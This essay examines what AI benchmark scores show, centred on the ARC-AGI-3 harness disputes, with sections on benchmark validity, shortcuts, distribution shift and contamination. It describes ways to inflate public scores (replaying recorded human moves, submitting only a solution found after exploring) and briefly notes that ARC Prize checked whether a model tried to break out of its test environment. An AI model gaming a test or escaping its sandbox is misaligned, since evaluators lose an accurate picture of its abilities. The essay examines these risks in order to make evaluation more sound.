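ARC Prize originally planned to ban special harnesses from its official leaderboard. Every model got the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win, and had no tools. ARC Prize wanted to exclude systems that had been trained or programmed for particular public games, or prepared for ARC-AGI-3 in general, for instance with generated look-alike games or strategies supplied by people. It argued that human testers had managed without such help, and that a generally intelligent system should too.

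ARC Prize also tested handmade harnesses. It had researchers build them using three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University, which let the model search its own history with Python code, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but on the game bp35 Opus scored 0% with or without it.

ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids and use the controls, which seems right, since Opus had played one game almost perfectly. It also concluded that a harness's success on games its designers had seen doesn't carry over to unseen games. The example doesn't support this very well, because the harness helped on one of the two games, tr87 and bp35, and failed on the other, though neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with.

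#### OpenAI's objection

In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official harness limited its models' performance. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That limit leaves room for at most 42 whole frames of 4,096 cells each, but a game can take hundreds of moves.

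OpenAI changed both settings to match how it runs models in its own products. The model kept its reasoning, and when the history became too long, the software condensed it instead of deleting the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

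OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument is good. Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can't is not playing under the same conditions. However, the standard harness still gives a model some memory. The model can keep notes, and deciding what to write is part of learning a new game.

Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less fair, but he considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder.

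#### Two harnesses, two questions

ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra then confirmed that the harness makes a large difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

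In the standard harness, more reasoning effort raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves, but it made little difference with the adapter. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to none.

The best explanation for Astra's results is that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at working out the games, and that the standard harness kept making it repeat work it had already done. Constantin's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. Sol had the same kind of help from its harness in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, although on the public games. Without that help, Astra did eight times as well as Sol.

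ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them. The standard score shows how models compare under identical conditions, including how well they take notes. The adapter score is a better guide to what a company's product can do. The two scores can rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses by 2 with an adapter. Adapter runs are also less open, because outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

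Neither score accounts for cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize's human testers each tried about nine games for roughly $130 plus bonuses, so each human attempt cost less than $20. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all the runs in the table above cost more.

### What are scores on the public games worth?

Some of the highest scores came from the 25 public games and shouldn't be compared directly with the other scores. To show how little such a score can mean, ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

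Researchers can also inflate a public score without copying anyone. If an agent explores a game for 300 moves, finds a ten-move solution and then submits only those ten moves, it appears to have solved the game at once, although the score is supposed to count all 310 moves. *Kepler* (2026), which presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, warns that its results came from replaying the final solution, not from a first encounter under the official rules, and so should not be treated as leaderboard scores.

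Public results are more useful for comparing harnesses under the same conditions. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a program that predicted what each action would do. Their harness checked the program against everything that had happened so far, used it to plan ahead, and stopped the plan as soon as a prediction failed.

With Claude Fable 5, this raised the score on the public games to 99.2%, from 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding harness. To see which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts:

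| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past events | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Plans continue after a failed prediction | 52.4% |

Because the model and games stayed the same, the drops are good evidence that each part helped. They don't show how the harness would do on the private games.

ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores, and it accepts a gap of up to 15 points when it checks an outside system on ARC-AGI-3. The gap is hard to interpret because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is easier. The technical report calls the public games "materially easier", while the current testing policy calls them harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical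 report better.

### Which principles held?

The penalty for wasted moves worked. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which no system could do by trying moves at random. But the score has a ceiling near human performance, so now that several models are close to 100%, it can't show which of them learns fastest. ARC Prize could still compare the number of actions directly, since it records every move.

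It is harder to say whether the private games kept companies from preparing their models. ARC Prize has not reported a leak. It requires companies not to retain the games, gives models no web access, and saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of its test environment. But the semi-private games have now passed through several companies' computers, and nobody outside those companies knows whether their models trained on similar generated games. Making the private games different from the public ones protects better against training on close imitations of the public games than against training on thousands of varied games with hidden rules.

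Results on another benchmark suggest that Astra's ability isn't limited to ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, also requires players to discover hidden rules, but it presents its games as short strings of text. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games at maximum effort in the basic harness. A model trained only to handle coloured grids would be unlikely to do this. However, broad practice at discovering rules, which many people would call learning, could have helped with both benchmarks.

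The plan to test every model without special software did not last. The Duke experiment had already shown that access to past moves could make a large difference, and ARC Prize might have avoided much of the dispute by reporting results from two harnesses from the start.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years and ARC-AGI-2 for a little over one, but ARC-AGI-3 went from release to a score of 99.9% in under six months. ARC Prize's policy is to release a new version roughly once a year, which was too slow this time.

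According to Faisal, ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Those tasks will be harder to score. In ARC-AGI-3, a program can immediately check whether a player has completed a level, but as Gangloff observed about mathematics, the value of a new concept may become clear only much later.

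## What may be inferred from success or failure on novel problems?

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model could win those games with the harness used. A broader conclusion, such as that the model can learn unfamiliar tasks in general, needs further premises. Concluding from a low score that a model can't learn unfamiliar tasks needs them too.

| Premise | Conclusion that needs it | What can make it false |
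|---|---|---|
| The items are new to the model | A pass shows the ability | Contamination, or practice on the same type of task |
| Solving the items needs the named ability | A pass shows the ability | A shortcut that also gives right answers |
| A model with the ability would solve the items | A failure shows that the ability is missing | A faulty item, an unsuitable harness or a misread instruction |
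| The ability carries over to other new tasks | The model will do well elsewhere | An ability narrower than its name |

The strength of the evidence depends on how often models with and without the ability would pass. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and then sees it attempt one item. With made-up pass rates, Bayes' rule gives these new estimates:

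| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Has a shortcut | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Unsuitable harness | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |

If a shortcut lets most models without the tested ability pass, both a pass and a failure are weaker evidence of whether a model has that ability. Adding more items doesn't help if the same shortcut works on all of them.

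### Does solving the items need the named ability?

LinkedIn tells some players of its puzzle games that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" because they finished quickly. Bean, Hafner and colleagues argue in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that AI researchers often make the same mistake of inferring intelligence from high scores, with more serious consequences.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers had checked how carefully benchmark designers connect their items to an ability. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, then used a keyword search and a language model to cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts selected 445 that introduced language model benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each.

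| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. These figures are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that organisations such as ARC Prize publish without peer review.

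Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability
- measure only that ability
- choose representative items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- compare models with proper statistics
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the test measures the ability

The AIME mathematics competition shows why representative items matter. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers.

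Their worked example is GSM8K, which they consider generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They are less satisfied with its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### From claim to evidence to item

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a procedure from educational testing to make this connection explicit. In evidence-centred benchmark design, the designer first states who will use the scores and for what purpose, then chooses the ability to test, the pool of items, the test conditions, the selection of items and the method of scoring. The designer must describe and justify each choice, and give some evidence that the justification is right.

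Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to three existing benchmarks and found that their designers had justified few of the many choices they described. For example, the evaluation suite HELM used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, partly to measure social bias. Its designers did not explain why answers to those questions would reveal bias.

Suppose a company has its own unpublished programming language and wants a model that can learn it from the manual. According to the manual, lists start at position 1 and a range includes both ends. In Python, lists start at 0 and a range leaves out its end.

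| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choose a model to write the company's code |
| Ability claimed | Writing correct programs in a new language from its manual |
| Evidence needed | Programs that follow the manual where it differs from familiar languages |
| Item | Print the sum of the second to fourth numbers in the list 5, 7, 1, 9, 4 |
| Test conditions | The same manual and tools for every model |
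| Selection | Several items for each unfamiliar rule |
| Score | Share of right answers, reported for each rule |

A correct program selects positions 2 to 4 and prints 17. If a model follows Python conventions, its program selects positions 1 to 4 and prints 22. The item therefore provides evidence of whether the model has learned how ranges work. Summing the whole list would be a weaker test, since a model could pass without learning this.

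Which methods are acceptable also depends on the intended use. The company only needs working code, so it shouldn't mind if a model writes a Python program to generate that code, as agents did on EsoLang-Bench.

### Do benchmarks measure separate abilities?

Designers can also compare their benchmark with others. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models or had formatting problems.

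Model rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as well as rankings from two reasoning tests or two knowledge tests. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how an item can require a different ability from the one it is meant to test. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

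A correlation between reasoning and knowledge doesn't prove that they are one ability, because a company that builds a stronger model usually improves both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such general ability. To find out which ability an item needs, a designer has to change the item, for example by supplying the knowledge and seeing whether the model still fails.

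### Accuracy on the line

Carry-over to other tasks looks more likely if models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on shifted ones and often found almost a straight line:

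Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit transform, converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain or lose. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, three models might score as follows:

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Gap in points |
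|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 84% | 69% | 15 |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 4 |

The gap shrinks even though all three models are on the same line, so a smaller gap in a stronger model does not by itself show that the model handles the shift unusually well.

The line explained 99.7% of the variation when the shifted data were a new collection of photographs in the same ten categories, and 98.4% when they were satellite images from later years. It fitted poorly for tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar tissue scored from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 95% on the new tissue.

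#### Can such a benchmark reveal shortcuts?

If the line held everywhere, developers could improve performance on new data by improving it on familiar data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the line often appears because the shortcuts still work on the benchmark's new data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube as treatment, so the model could look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

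Suppose one model looks only for the tube and another examines the lung. With made-up figures, and equal numbers of healthy and collapsed lungs, they might score:

| The model relies on | Familiar hospital | New hospital with a worse scanner | Patients before treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tube | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| The lung | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The task is harder at the new hospital, but the shortcut still works there, so the worse method still ranks first. Only testing on untreated patients reveals the problem, because none of them has a tube. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on shortcuts. They show that when those conditions hold, accuracy before the shift should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy after it, but most of the leading benchmarks they examined had such a correlation.

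The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because too few items or many wrong answers in its key would also scatter the models. A line can also appear because the task offers no useful shortcut, and then the prediction is sound. The designer needs to know which shortcut a shift is meant to break.

An average score can also hide failures on unfamiliar problems. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of items on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Such a search can find patterns that arose by chance, so a designer who uses one should confirm the result on models not used in the search.

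In language tasks, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found a straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data for most of their datasets. But on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy on shifted data first fell as accuracy on familiar data rose, and then recovered. People had written that test's items to fool models, which may explain the initial fall.

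A lead on one dataset can also nearly disappear on another that poses the same task. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), two small models scored 0.755 and 0.346, on a scale from 0 to 1, when reading chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. On X-rays from another source, their scores fell by 61% and 30%, to roughly 0.29 and 0.24, which shrank the stronger model's lead from 0.41 to about 0.05.

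### The Oracle Performance Gap

Developers often hold back some of a benchmark's problems and take success on them as a sign of generalisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, questioned this for models trained by reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another, the oracle, on its test problems, then tested both on the test problems.

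OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

OPG stands for Oracle Performance Gap. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark and training method | Before training | Ordinary copy | Oracle | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), reinforcement learning | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
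| HeadQA (healthcare questions), reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |
| MATH, supervised training | 68.8% | 42.0% | 64.2% | 34.58% |

After reinforcement learning, the oracle model, which had practised on the actual test problems, did almost no better than a model trained on the training problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two sets of problems are too alike for the test to distinguish generalisation from fitting familiar patterns.

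The gap alone doesn't establish this, because a model that generalised perfectly would also have a gap of zero. The gap also depends on the training method, as the supervised result on the same benchmark shows. One reason may be that the reinforcement learning here gave the model feedback only on whether its final answer was right, which leaves less to memorise than a written solution does.

Their further experiments are more informative, and each supports a principle for designing benchmarks:

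- **Report results by difficulty.** Five copies of a model, each trained on one level of MATH, had nearly the same average score. But copies trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones.
- **Test at several distances from the training data.** After training on 2,000 closely related problems, the 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar test problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar.
- **Include counterfactual problems.** A changed rule might put addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. The 7B model's score fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones.

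Each distance group had only 80 problems, so the loss of 2.5 points could be chance. The steady decline with distance is better evidence, since a smaller model showed it too. A human check of 50 altered problems found about 95% solvable, so faulty items probably don't explain most of the counterfactual drop. The models were small, however, and extra difficulty may have contributed. (The paper's abstract gives a different list of principles: sufficient difficulty, balanced evaluation and distributional robustness.)

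### Do different novelty benchmarks agree?

If several benchmarks measure a general ability to handle new problems, they should rank models in much the same way. Published evidence from 2026 is limited. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, adapted a detective board game in which the evidence arrives in stages and players answer open-ended questions. They compared models' scores on it with scores on other benchmarks:

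| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | 0.87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam | 0.84 |
| ARC-AGI-1 and the detective game | 0.73 |
| ARC-AGI-2 and the detective game | 0.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 and Chatbot Arena | 0.47 |

Models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 correlate almost as closely with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam as with their scores on ARC-AGI-2's predecessor. ARC puzzles require very little knowledge and the exam requires a great deal, so the correlation probably reflects how strong the models are overall. This correlation is weak evidence for a separate skill of dealing with novelty. The comparison covers only models from 2025 or earlier that had taken every test.

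High agreement across all models can also hide disagreement among the best ones. If the leading models vary only 30% as much as the full group, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation of 0.87 across the full group falls to about 0.47 among the leaders. For example, two models that tied on Epoch AI's combined index scored 17 points apart on its staff tasks.

*BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that test questions relevant to the same skill can rank models differently, sometimes in the opposite order.

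A model can also pass different items from one run to the next. According to *PotARCin* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 185 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. The totals support a claim about how often the model succeeds, but a single pass doesn't show that it can reliably solve that puzzle. Success was unreliable even though these were public training puzzles and OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-5.4's predecessor, o3, on ARC-AGI-1 training data.

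### Did the ability grow, or did the task become familiar?

When scores on a benchmark rise from almost nothing to almost 100% within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, models may have become better at handling new problems, or developers may have made that type of problem familiar to them. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Check | If the ability grew | If the task became familiar |
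|---|---|---|
| Test the same ability in a very different format | The new model keeps most of its gain | It loses most of its gain |
| Give old and new models equal practice | The new model stays well ahead | The old model nearly catches up |
| Train a small, weak model on look-alike items | It still does badly | It does well too |
| Compare items at increasing distance from the public ones | The gain holds up | The gain fades |
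| Test models that finished training before the benchmark's format was known | Strong ones do well | They do badly |

Suppose an old model scores 10% and a new one 90%. After equal practice on similar tasks, they score 70% and 92%. The lead has fallen from 80 points to 22, so most of the original difference could have come from differences in earlier practice. But the new model had little room to improve, which may also have narrowed the gap. Harder items would give both models room to improve.

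GPT-6 Astra's success on DiG-bench's text games favours the first reading of the ARC-AGI-3 results. Giving older models equal practice would be a stronger check, but outsiders can't do this with most commercial models. The two readings also no longer differ if the ability grew through broad practice at discovering rules.

### Does distance from the training data matter?

Someone choosing a model for a job may not care which reading is right. A model that handles insurance claims well is useful even if it saw a million similar claims in training. On this view, a benchmark should sample the work people want done, however familiar that work is to the model.

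shash42 gives a reason why novelty still matters to users. People want slightly different things, and their wants change. Once a model can do one kind of task, they try it on new kinds and discover new failures. The situations they bring may differ from the training data only in subtle ways, so a test of usefulness needs small, realistic changes more than exotic puzzles. shash42 also recommends measuring how efficiently models learn from interaction.

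An insurer could test models on next month's claims, including any that fall under newly changed rules. If the models do as well on those as on older claims, the new claims' distance from the training data hardly matters for that job. If they do worse, the insurer has found a kind of novelty that affects its work. Distance matters more when users can't foresee what they will ask, or when a rare failure would do serious harm. It also matters for measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it, because his definition accounts for how much preparation a system needed.
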